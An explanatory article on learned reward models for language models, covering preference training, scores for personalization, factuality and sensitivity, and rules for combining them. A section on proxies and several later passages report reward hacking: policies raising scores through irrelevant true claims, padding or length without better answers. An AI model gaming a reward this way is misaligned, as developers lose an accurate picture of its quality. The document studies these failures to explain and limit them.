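# Scoring Language Model Answers with Separate Learned Rewards for Personalization, Factuality and Sensitivity

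## Scoring a text with several learned rewards

A reward model, or scorer, is a learned function that takes a request and an answer and returns a number, higher for a better answer. Developers of large language models use reward models to compare systems, pick the best of several candidate answers, and train the language models. A single reward model's score usually represents overall quality. Developers can also use several reward models side by side, which is useful for an assistant that adapts to individual users. One score can measure how well an answer suits the user and another whether its claims are true, with a penalty for offensive, unsafe or private content.

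The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on a score shifts these token probabilities.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

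Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the scorer has to find numbers that would explain many thousands of such choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

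P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100.

Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. If the annotator chose A, the loss in this example is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.70, and the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The scorer is usually a converted language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

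The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero point of a reward model arbitrary for each prompt and warns against reading the score as an absolute measurement. A score of 2.0 does not mean "good". Scores from different scorers also don't share a unit, which causes problems when adding them.

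### What developers do with a score

The simplest use of the rewards is grading. A developer scores two systems' outputs on the same requests and compares the average scores, without changing the language model.

A score can also steer the output without retraining. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reward-guided decoding, a scorer influences the choice of each next token.

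Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of a high-scoring answer more probable and those of a low-scoring answer less probable. The size of the update depends on the answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also clips each update so that no token's probability moves far in one step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same request and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

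Trainers usually subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the price. The problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive: multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, one of them scoring a single point higher. With β = 1 the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. So a low price leaves nearly everything to the scorer, and how much harm that does depends on how good the scorer is.

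### The three scores

Suppose a runner asks her assistant to draft a message telling her club that a stress fracture will keep her away for two months.

A personalization reward measures how well an answer suits the user, who may like short, dry messages. It is a function of the request, the answer and the user, and the scorer usually infers the user's tastes from a small record of past choices. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) define the reward this way in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* and use it for both training and best-of-n.

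A factuality reward measures how far evidence supports the claims in an answer. A common version, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives as a formula, splits the answer into single claims, checks each against retrieved documents and returns the fraction supported. If an answer makes four claims about how fractures heal and the documents support three, it scores 0.75. Support from the retrieved documents is close to truth, but the two can differ when the search misses relevant evidence.

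The sensitivity penalty subtracts points for content that should not be there. "Sensitivity" is not a standard term. Papers refer to toxicity, harmlessness, safety or privacy, which cover at least three problems that need different scorers: offensive content, unsafe advice and the disclosure of private details. Offensive language mostly shows in the words themselves, so *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) could use an existing classifier, Perspective. It rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), and the reward is one minus that rating. Unsafe advice can be polite, and recognizing it takes knowledge of medicine or chemistry. Disclosure depends on whose detail it is and who will read it. If the runner once told her assistant that she takes an antidepressant, a sentence mentioning it would be fine in a note to her doctor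 but a serious mistake in the message to her club. A toxicity classifier would score the same sentence identically in both, so a good toxicity score is very weak evidence that a text protects privacy.

### What a single overall score conceals

If the draft gets a personalization reward of 0.9 and a factuality reward of 0.4, and a second draft gets 0.4 and 0.9, both total 1.3. The total doesn't show which message is charming but wrong and which is stiff but correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of single-number reward models in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, noting that a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can score alike for different reasons.

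A bigger scorer does not help with this. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that a single output gives the policy one dimension of feedback, however much the network computes internally. Fitting one reward also relies on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, which shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the preferences that annotators express meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift, depend on framing, and are "multidimensional, squashed into one number".

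Wu and colleagues give the most concrete evidence that this matters in practice. They trained a question-answering model in two ways, once on a single preference score and once on separate scores for relevance, factuality and completeness. (Of the three scores above, this experiment covers only factuality; their toxicity work was separate.) Training on the single score raised the share of sentences free of factual errors from 74.9% to 78.1%, as measured by their factuality scorer, but lowered the share of relevant passages from 51.3% to 48.2%. Human annotators also saw both changes. This trade-off was visible only because the qualities were measured separately. Overall quality also seems harder to learn. Their preference scorer predicted 57.2% of human choices, where guessing gives 50%, while the completeness scorer got 70.9% of its comparisons right. The two figures come from different sets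 of pairs, so the gap is only suggestive.

Besides helping with diagnosis, separate scores should make priorities adjustable. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the other two weights fixed, answers became almost 50% longer, the share of sentences that passed the factuality scorer rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, and the share of relevant passages fell from 63.7% to 42.5%. The adjustment worked, but it traded relevance for factuality, and each setting needed its own training run. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the repeated runs by writing the desired weights at the start of the prompt, so that one trained model can follow many different priorities.

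Separate scores also let a developer vary the personalization reward from user to user while keeping the factuality reward the same for everyone, including users who like flattery. Lee and colleagues point out that if one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, a shared reward model averages their preferences and rates both answers about the same, which serves neither user.

### Proxies and reward hacking

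All of these scores are proxies: they are measurable substitutes for what the developer wants, and may not match it. Learned reward models are one kind of proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two others: fixed rules, such as a check on the final answer to a sum, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers.

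Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term more narrowly, for training that moves the policy towards answers with a high proxy score while the real objective gets worse. They trace it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a rising score generally goes with better answers. Later, the policy reaches kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the scores are unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the proxy reward climbing there while true quality falls. This is the main argument for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the kind of text the scorer was trained on.

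A factuality reward can credit claims that are true but irrelevant. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods for making models more factual. One of them credits any claim that evidence supports, whether or not it is relevant to the request, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained such irrelevant claims. When the team filtered out irrelevant claims, measured precision dropped by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answered at length.

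Splitting one overall score into three makes some failures visible and lets one score limit the effect of another, but each of the three can still be wrong in its own way.

### Weighted sub-rewards in a 2020 dialogue system

That last idea is older than today's assistants. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to open-ended dialogue in 2016, but without using facts about the speaker. *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) added those facts, aiming for a chatbot that did not contradict its own character. It used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowd workers who each played a character described in four or five short sentences, such as "i work as a car salesman". The "persona" and "facts" therefore describe the chatbot's character, not the user. This makes the work a precursor of both the personalization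 and the factuality reward, though not quite the same as either.

Their reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

| Sub-reward | How they calculated it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the persona | A classifier's average probability that the reply follows from each fact, minus twice its probability of contradiction | 0.40 |
| Coherence | Similarity between the reply and the previous message | 0.16 |
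| Fluency | How probable a language model finds the reply | 0.22 |
| Non-repetition | One minus the share of repeated words | 0.22 |

They tried more than two dozen combinations of weights and kept the one whose replies overlapped most with human-written ones. The exact weights are not very reliable, because changing one weight by 0.05 could lower the overlap score from 20.25 to 17.64.

One chatbot was trained on persona consistency alone, without the other three parts of the reward. When its character liked hunting, it answered a greeting with "hunting hunting hunting", and answered a question about its hobbies the same way. By the scorer's measure, 34.0% of this model's replies agreed with the persona, compared with 14.1% under the full reward, but repetition was also higher, at 36.2% compared with 9.6%.

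Seven human judges read 100 samples and marked 52.7% of replies as consistent with the persona when all four parts were in place, up from 43.7% before reinforcement learning. Contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. The sample is small, but it is stronger evidence than the automatic evaluation, which used the same classifier that had supplied the reward. On the full evaluation set, that classifier rated 83% of the trained model's replies as neutral, neither consistent nor contradictory. The judges rated 33% of the replies in their sample as neutral. Mesgar and colleagues attribute the difference to people's use of common sense, which the classifier lacks.

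## How the three kinds of scorer are built

The 2020 chatbot was given a written list of facts about its character. Users seldom give an assistant such a list about themselves, so a personalization scorer has to infer their tastes, usually from a handful of choices between answers. An ordinary reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, more than anyone will make for their own assistant. Most methods therefore learn nearly all of the scorer from other people's data and fit only a small part to the new user.

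### Personalization: a user as a mixture of shared tastes

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward of user i as a weighted sum of J base rewards that all users share:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, each φ is a learned score, and the λs are the user's weights. The method is called PReF.

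Suppose the two base rewards are brevity and warmth. A curt draft of the runner's message scores 0.8 for brevity and −0.3 for warmth, and a chatty draft scores −0.4 and 0.6. The runner's weights are 2 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, so the weighted totals are 1.45 for the curt draft and −0.5 for the chatty one. She picks the curt draft about 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. The totals are −0.2 and 1.0 for a clubmate with weights of 0.5 and 2, who picks the curt draft about 23% of the time.

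To learn the base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues need data in which several users judge the same pairs of answers. They arrange the choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and look for a few numbers per row and per column whose products reproduce the grid. A standard matrix method (singular value decomposition) gives a first guess, and training on the Bradley–Terry loss refines it. The solution is not unique, because the base rewards can be stretched or mixed without altering any prediction if the weights are adjusted to compensate. The base rewards also have no names, so the team had GPT-4 look at the answers that scored highest and lowest on each one and suggest a label, such as "Informal vs. Formal".

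For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and PReF fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression with one unknown per base reward. There are few unknowns, because on PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement. PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, it finds the combination of weights that the choices so far determine least, and generates a pair of responses that differ in that respect. If the runner has already chosen four times between short and long drafts, a fifth such choice adds little information, so the next pair might be equal in length, with one draft formal and the other casual. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than forty random ones.

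In tests with simulated users, a judge preferred the personalized answer to the ordinary one 77% of the time after the user had answered five questions, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The gains flatten out at roughly ten questions, though ten may not always be enough. Shenfeld and colleagues give a range of 10 to 20 and used 15 in their trial with 28 volunteers.

The weak point is that the base rewards mostly reflect language models' predictions of what people with different tastes would choose. In one of the two datasets, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. The other dataset was PRISM, whose participants almost never judged the same pair of answers, so the team filled the gaps with choices made by language models.

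*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. PReF allows negative weights, so a single base reward for brevity serves both people who want short answers and people who want long ones, whereas LoRe needs another base reward that scores long answers higher. The simplest version of LoRe freezes an existing reward model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs several scores instead of a single score. LoRe fits a new user's weights to whatever comparisons are available and doesn't choose which questions to ask.

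Neither method can distinguish between two drafts that have identical scores on every base reward. In the formula, the gap between them is zero whatever the weights are, so the scorer predicts that every user is indifferent. For example, if no base reward responds to exclamation marks, the scorer can't account for a runner's hatred of them, however many answers she gives.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

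When a user has made only a few comparisons, fitting has to stop after a few small steps, so the final weights stay close to their starting values, which therefore matter a lot. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted sum and train those starting values. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model to learn new tasks from few examples.

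The algorithm splits each training user's comparisons into two sets. It copies the shared starting weights, adjusts the copy with a few steps on the first set, and measures the adjusted copy's loss on the second. It then updates both the shared starting weights and the base rewards to lower this loss. This trains the starting weights to adapt well to a user from a few examples, even if they suit no user before adjustment.

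Averaging the loss over all users would favour common tastes, because a starting point that works for the majority has a low average loss. Cai and colleagues therefore give extra weight to users whose loss remains high after adaptation. This should help people with unusual preferences, but careless clicking can also produce a high loss, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two cases.

### Scorers that read a description of the user

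A scorer can take a written description of the user as an extra input, instead of a list of weights. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduce PLUS, a method that trains one language model to summarize the user and another to score answers using that summary.

The summarizer is trained without example summaries. Its reward is the log of the probability that the scorer, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual choice. Suppose a summary mentions that the runner likes short, dry messages, and the scorer then puts her preferred draft 1.5 points ahead. The summarizer's reward is log 0.82, or −0.20. With a vague summary, the lead might be only 0.1, and the reward would fall to −0.64. Updates alternate between the two models, so the scorer learns to use the summaries and the summarizer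 learns to include information that helps the scorer predict choices. Without this training, summaries tend to describe the wrong preference. In a test where half the users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs, an untrained summarizer wrote that one user liked short, factual information.

A text summary also transfers better than a vector of learned numbers. Nam and colleagues trained several scorers on cat and dog lovers, then tested them on people who preferred rabbits or birds. PLUS predicted about 94% of choices correctly, while a method that encodes each user as a vector did no better than guessing. Users can read a summary, and Nam and colleagues suggest letting them edit it. But the summarizer's reward does not penalize including private facts. If the runner's medication helps to predict which answers she prefers, training favours a summary that mentions it. Nam and colleagues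 recommend removing sensitive information before any such training.

Their experiments also show why a personalization reward cannot replace a factuality reward. In one dataset, the simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty, and the team kept only the answer pairs on which the two groups disagreed. A scorer that correctly predicts the helpfulness group's preferences therefore always ranks the less honest answer higher.

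Tastes also vary with the situation. The runner may want a two-line message for her club but a full explanation when she asks how bones heal. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. The model uses the user's past choices and any stated wishes to write a description of the user for the present situation, then writes a list of weighted criteria and grades each answer against those criteria.

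Training starts with example assessments that the team filtered for quality, followed by reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. An assessment earns one point if it rates the answer the user preferred above the other, and an LLM judge adds up to one more for how well its criteria cover the user's stated preferences. The team sets the weight of each part. Training uses the stated preferences to grade the assessments, so that the finished scorer can work without them. The last stage focuses on difficult pairs.

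In use, P-GenRM scores an answer several times and averages the scores. It also scores the answer on behalf of several similar users, averages those scores, and adds the two averages together. This makes the result more stable when the user's history is short. But the two averages count equally in the formula, so other people's tastes supply half of the score, which disadvantages users whose preferences differ from those of their nearest neighbours.

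### Simulated users made from reward models

Real people rarely give enough feedback to develop these methods, so many researchers simulate users. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight answers each, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of ten weights that add up to one, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its ten scores. A parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. When α is small, each user follows almost exactly one reward model, and when it is large, all the users agree.

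The simulated users disagree with one another. A single answer won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when the team told a reward model to judge as people of various descriptions. On an opinion survey, the spread of the users' answers was closer to the US public's than the spread for language models in an earlier study. But a group can have a realistic spread of opinions even if none of its members is realistic, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people.

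There are two further reasons to interpret PersonalLLM results with care. PReF, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared rewards, and PersonalLLM builds its users the same way. Good results on it therefore show that a method can recover the weights, but not whether human tastes have this form. Zollo and colleagues also chose answers that differ little in misinformation or toxicity, so that only taste would separate them. As a result, the benchmark leaves out cases where the answer a user likes best is false or harmful.

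*PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness in personalized reward models, reuses the ten-model scheme with 100 users and sets α to 0.001 to get stronger preferences. Zollo and colleagues found that users already cluster tightly around the ten reward models when α is 0.01, so the 100 users in *PAFO* probably have little more than ten distinct sets of preferences.

### Factuality: support from a source text

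A factuality scorer needs a reference to compare the answer with. In the simplest case, the reference is a text that the answer should follow, such as an article the user wants summarized. An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It is trained on pairs of texts that annotators have sorted into these three classes. Mesgar and colleagues used such a classifier to compare the chatbot's replies with its character, and one can also check a summary against an article, sentence by sentence.

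This is quick and needs no search, but the classifier checks the summary only against the source. If the article has a wrong date, a summary that copies it scores higher than one that corrects it. And most questions to an assistant don't come with a source text.

### Factuality: checking each claim by search

For open questions, the scorer uses a language model to decide whether search results support each claim in the answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) made this fast enough for reinforcement learning. They modified VeriScore, an existing checker that uses Google Search, to extract and check all of an answer's claims in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds.

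The fraction of claims with support is a poor reward by itself. One correct fact earns full marks, and so do fifty, but fifty are much harder to get right, so a model can raise its score by saying less. Counting facts creates a different problem. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, and followed this with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore use a reward with three parts:

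R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that are supported. The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second part rewards detail. The third part depends on whether the original model, before any of this training, judges the new answer to be better than one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

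Take two answers in which 80% of the claims have support. The short one makes 5 claims and the long one makes 50. With λ and μ both at 0.1, natural logarithms, and both answers beating the reference, the rewards are:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims / all claims | 4 / 5 | 40 / 50 |
| Precision part, F/(T + 1) | 0.667 | 0.784 |
| Detail part, 0.1 × log(1 + F) | 0.161 | 0.371 |
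| Relevance part | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.928 | 1.256 |

The long answer scores 0.33 higher although it is no more accurate. If it made 86 claims with the same 40 supported, more than half of its claims would lack support, but it would still have the higher score, at 0.931.

About a third of the long answer's lead in the table comes from the 1 in the denominator, not from the detail part. The 1 lowers a short answer's score more than a long one's, so a single correct claim earns only 0.5 for precision, while fifty correct claims earn 0.98. This matters because the main model in Chen and colleagues has λ = 0, which removes the detail part. They tried detail weights of 0.01 and 0.1 in comparison runs, and at 0.1 a judge liked the trained model's answers less than the original model's. Without the detail part, the short answer scores 0.767 and the long one 0.884, but further length soon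 adds little. Doubling the long answer to 100 claims adds only 0.008 to the precision part. With λ = 0.1, that doubling and each one after it would also add 0.068 for detail.

The relevance part is also small. With λ = 0, a long answer that loses to the reference scores 0.784, slightly more than a short answer that beats the reference. But the algorithm compares four answers from the same model to the same question, and these will rarely differ so much in length. When answers are similar in length and precision, 0.1 is enough to decide the ranking.

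A checker of this type depends on its search results and on the model that reads them. Chen and colleagues did not have people confirm the verdicts, because of the cost, which was about $4 per answer in an earlier study. A search also can't confirm that the runner has a stress fracture. The checker will either skip that sentence or count it as unsupported, depending on how it extracts claims, and neither result shows whether the sentence is true.

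### Factuality: a scorer that needs no search

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the searching before training. They sample eight answers per question from the model they are about to train, extract the claims, and use a verifier to label each claim as supported, refuted or undecided based on ten documents from a copy of Wikipedia. They then train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to score any claim's truthfulness between 0 and 1 without using any documents. An answer's truthfulness reward is the average score of its claims.

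Averaging claim scores has the same weakness as plain precision, because one claim with a score of 0.95 beats twenty claims that average 0.90. To counter this, Li, Wang and colleagues keep a checklist of supported facts for each question, rather than adding a bonus for detail. The model earns a recall reward equal to the fraction of the list that its answer covers, so an answer that states one of ten listed facts gets 0.1. For a question about Leon Wildes, facts about immigration law would earn nothing unless they were on the list. The team also subtracts points for excessive length, so the two factuality rewards push in opposite directions on long answers.

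The checklist only contains facts that the model produced in at least one of its eight attempts. A correct fact outside the list doesn't count toward recall, and a small model scores its truthfulness. The small model's training data included no undecided claims, so its scores for claims that Wikipedia can't settle are unreliable. It also has no information about events after July 2025, the date of the Wikipedia copy.

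### Sensitivity: a cost learned separately

A choice of the better answer overall mixes helpfulness with harm. Dai and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF* (2023), separated the two judgements. Annotators said which answer was more helpful and, as a separate question, which was more harmful. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness choices trained an ordinary reward model and the rest trained a cost model C, with this loss for each pair:

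−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and each s is +1 if the annotators marked that answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Because zero is the border between safe and unsafe, rather than arbitrary as in an ordinary reward model, a developer can set a limit on the cost instead of just adding it to a sum.

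### Sensitivity: many rules, weighted by entropy

A single cost score still combines insults, dangerous advice and leaked secrets into one number. A multi-head reward model scores an answer separately on each of several written rules, such as one against stereotyping by race, gender or sexual orientation. For *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to help pick ten rules from a pool of a hundred. They had a large language model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

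They then had to decide how much each rule should count, and for this they used the entropy of its ratings:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers that receive each possible rating. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings spread evenly over the scale. The team found that the higher a rule's entropy, the less often the rule picked the answer that people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. So they set each rule's weight in proportion to e^(−H/τ), with τ = 2.

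For example, suppose one rule gives 90% of answers the top rating and 10% the bottom one, so its entropy is 0.33. A second rule spreads its ratings evenly over five levels, so its entropy is 1.61. If these were the only two rules, their weights would be about 0.66 and 0.34. The adjustment is mild. On a safety benchmark, it raised accuracy by three percentage points over equal weights.

Li, Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why this works. It shows that training gives almost no weight to a rule whose ratings have no connection with which answer is right, but a rule can have high entropy and still be accurate. For example, a rule that gives 1 to every good answer and 0 to every bad one is never wrong, and if there are equally many of each, its ratings have the highest entropy possible with two values. The link between entropy and inaccuracy is therefore an observation about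 ten rules and two datasets, and a developer with other rules should check that it holds.

Entropy doesn't measure how serious a violation is, either. With ten equally weighted rules, an answer that breaks the privacy rule completely and follows the other nine still scores 0.9.

### Sensitivity: names and recognizable style

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, train a model to rewrite people's posts so that others can use the text without learning who wrote it. The reward has one part for explicit identifiers, one for style, and one for keeping the meaning close to the original.

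Software finds the identifiers (names, places, dates and contact details) in the original, and the rewrite loses points for those that remain. Style is harder to measure, so the team trained a network to tell bloggers apart by their posts. The network gives each text a position in a space where texts by the same author lie close together. A good rewrite moves away from the original's position without ending up far from everyone else's texts, because an unusual style is easy to recognize. A minimum spanning tree, which links all the stored texts by the shortest total distance, shows which ones stand apart.

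Neither part fully covers what a reader can infer. Shi and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions a late-night bite at a taco truck after a day of coding. The sentence names no place, but a reader could guess at a city full of technology companies.

The style part also conflicts with personalization, because it gives higher scores to text that doesn't sound like the runner, and she wants messages that do. That makes sense for a public dataset, where the readers are strangers, but her running club already knows who is writing.

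### The same detail for different readers

The antidepressant belongs in a note to the runner's doctor but not in the message to her club. It also belongs in some answers to the runner herself, since leaving it out could be dangerous if she asks whether she can take a painkiller with it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this standard contextual integrity, which means that information should be passed on in keeping with the expectations under which someone shared it. The runner told her assistant about the medication to get advice, and telling the club breaks that expectation.

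A scorer given only the text can't apply this standard, because it penalizes a sentence equally wherever it appears. A penalty large enough to keep the fact out of the club message will also make the medical answer worse, and one small enough to leave the medical answer alone can let the fact into the message. The scorer also needs to be given the text's readers and purpose. The request often contains some of this, since "write to my club" names the readers. But an assistant can draw on a stored profile whenever it drafts something, and a scorer trained on conversations between one user and one assistant has had little chance to learn that the person reading the draft may not be the person reading the message.

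| Scorer | Inputs | Training labels | Output scale | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of base rewards (PReF, LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling) | Request, answer, the user's weights | Choices between answers, with a record of who chose | Any number; only gaps have meaning | Tastes that no base reward responds to |
| Summary-based scorer (PLUS) | Request, answer, written summary of the user | Choices between answers, with each user's past conversations | Any number; only gaps have meaning | Whatever the summary leaves out |
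| Generative personal scorer (P-GenRM) | Request, answer, past choices, stated wishes | Choices between answers, and an LLM judge's ratings of the assessments | A grade taken from the written assessment | Users unlike their nearest neighbours |
| Entailment classifier | Source text, sentence from the answer | Pairs of texts sorted as supporting, contradicting or neither | Probability from 0 to 1 | Errors and gaps in the source |
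| Claim checking by search, with detail and relevance | Request, answer, search results, reference answer | None of its own; it prompts existing language models | −1 for a wrong format, otherwise 0 upwards; no upper limit if detail counts | Favours length; can't check private facts |
| Truthfulness model without search | A single claim | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 0 to 1 | Recent events and claims that Wikipedia can't settle |
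| Cost model (Safe RLHF) | Request, answer | Choices of the more harmful answer, and safe or unsafe marks | Any number; above zero means unsafe | Who will read the text |
| Safety rules weighted by entropy (ENCORE) | Request, answer | A language model's ratings on ten rules | 0 to 1 | How serious a violation is |
| Privacy reward for rewriting | Original text, rewritten text | Author names on blog posts, for the style part | A combined score for privacy and meaning | Readers who may properly know the detail |

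## The mathematics of combining several scores

A developer with three scorers needs a rule for combining their scores into one choice or training signal. Different rules can favour different answers even when every score is accurate.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a message to colleagues about the snacks at an office party. The assistant has stored some of the user's tastes and a medical diagnosis. It writes four drafts, and each draft gets a personalization score P, a factuality score F and a sensitivity score S. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and a high S is bad.

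| Draft | P | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B: tailored, but reveals the user's diagnosis | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C: tailored, with an invented fact | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| D: mildly tailored | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Most people would probably send D.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule gives each draft the total aP + bF − cS, where a, b and c are fixed weights. Three choices of weights produce three different winners:

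| Weights (a, b, c) | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.30 + 0.95 − 0 = 1.25 | 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.80 = 1.00 | 0.95 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 1.30 | 0.60 + 0.90 − 0.05 = 1.45 | D |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.60 + 0.95 − 0 = 1.55 | 1.80 + 0.90 − 0.80 = 1.90 | 1.90 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 2.25 | 1.20 + 0.90 − 0.05 = 2.05 | C |
| (3, 3, 1) | 0.90 + 2.85 − 0 = 3.75 | 2.70 + 2.70 − 0.80 = 4.60 | 2.85 + 1.20 − 0.05 = 4.00 | 1.80 + 2.70 − 0.05 = 4.45 | B |

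The ratio of two weights determines how much a difference in one score counts against a difference in the other. B has 0.30 more personalization than D, the same factuality and 0.75 more sensitivity, so it beats D when 0.30a is greater than 0.75c, or when personalization has more than 2.5 times the weight of sensitivity. Similarly, C beats D when personalization has more than about 1.4 times the weight of factuality. A developer might choose (3, 3, 1) to stress both usefulness and truth, without noticing that tripling those two weights has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the sensitivity weight to a third.

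### What training does with the total

Best-of-n returns the draft with the highest total score, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty spreads probability over all the drafts. The exact solution for a single reward also holds for a weighted total of several rewards, as a short derivation shows.

Write R(y) for the total of answer y, π₀(y) for its probability under the starting model and π(y) for its probability under the trained policy. The solution is

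π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of R, the training objective, average R − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the unique best policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give this solution for any number of weighted rewards. Because R is a sum, the exponential splits into factors, one per score:

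π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(aP/β) × e^(bF/β) × e^(−cS/β)

Suppose the four drafts are equally likely at the start and the weights are (1, 1, 1). With β = 0.1, D gets 73% of the probability, C 16%, A 10% and B 0.8%. With β = 1, D gets 30%, and B, which reveals the diagnosis, still gets 19%. Dividing β by ten has the same effect as multiplying every weight by ten, so published weights are hard to interpret without β, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

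### The Pareto front and the objection to weighted sums

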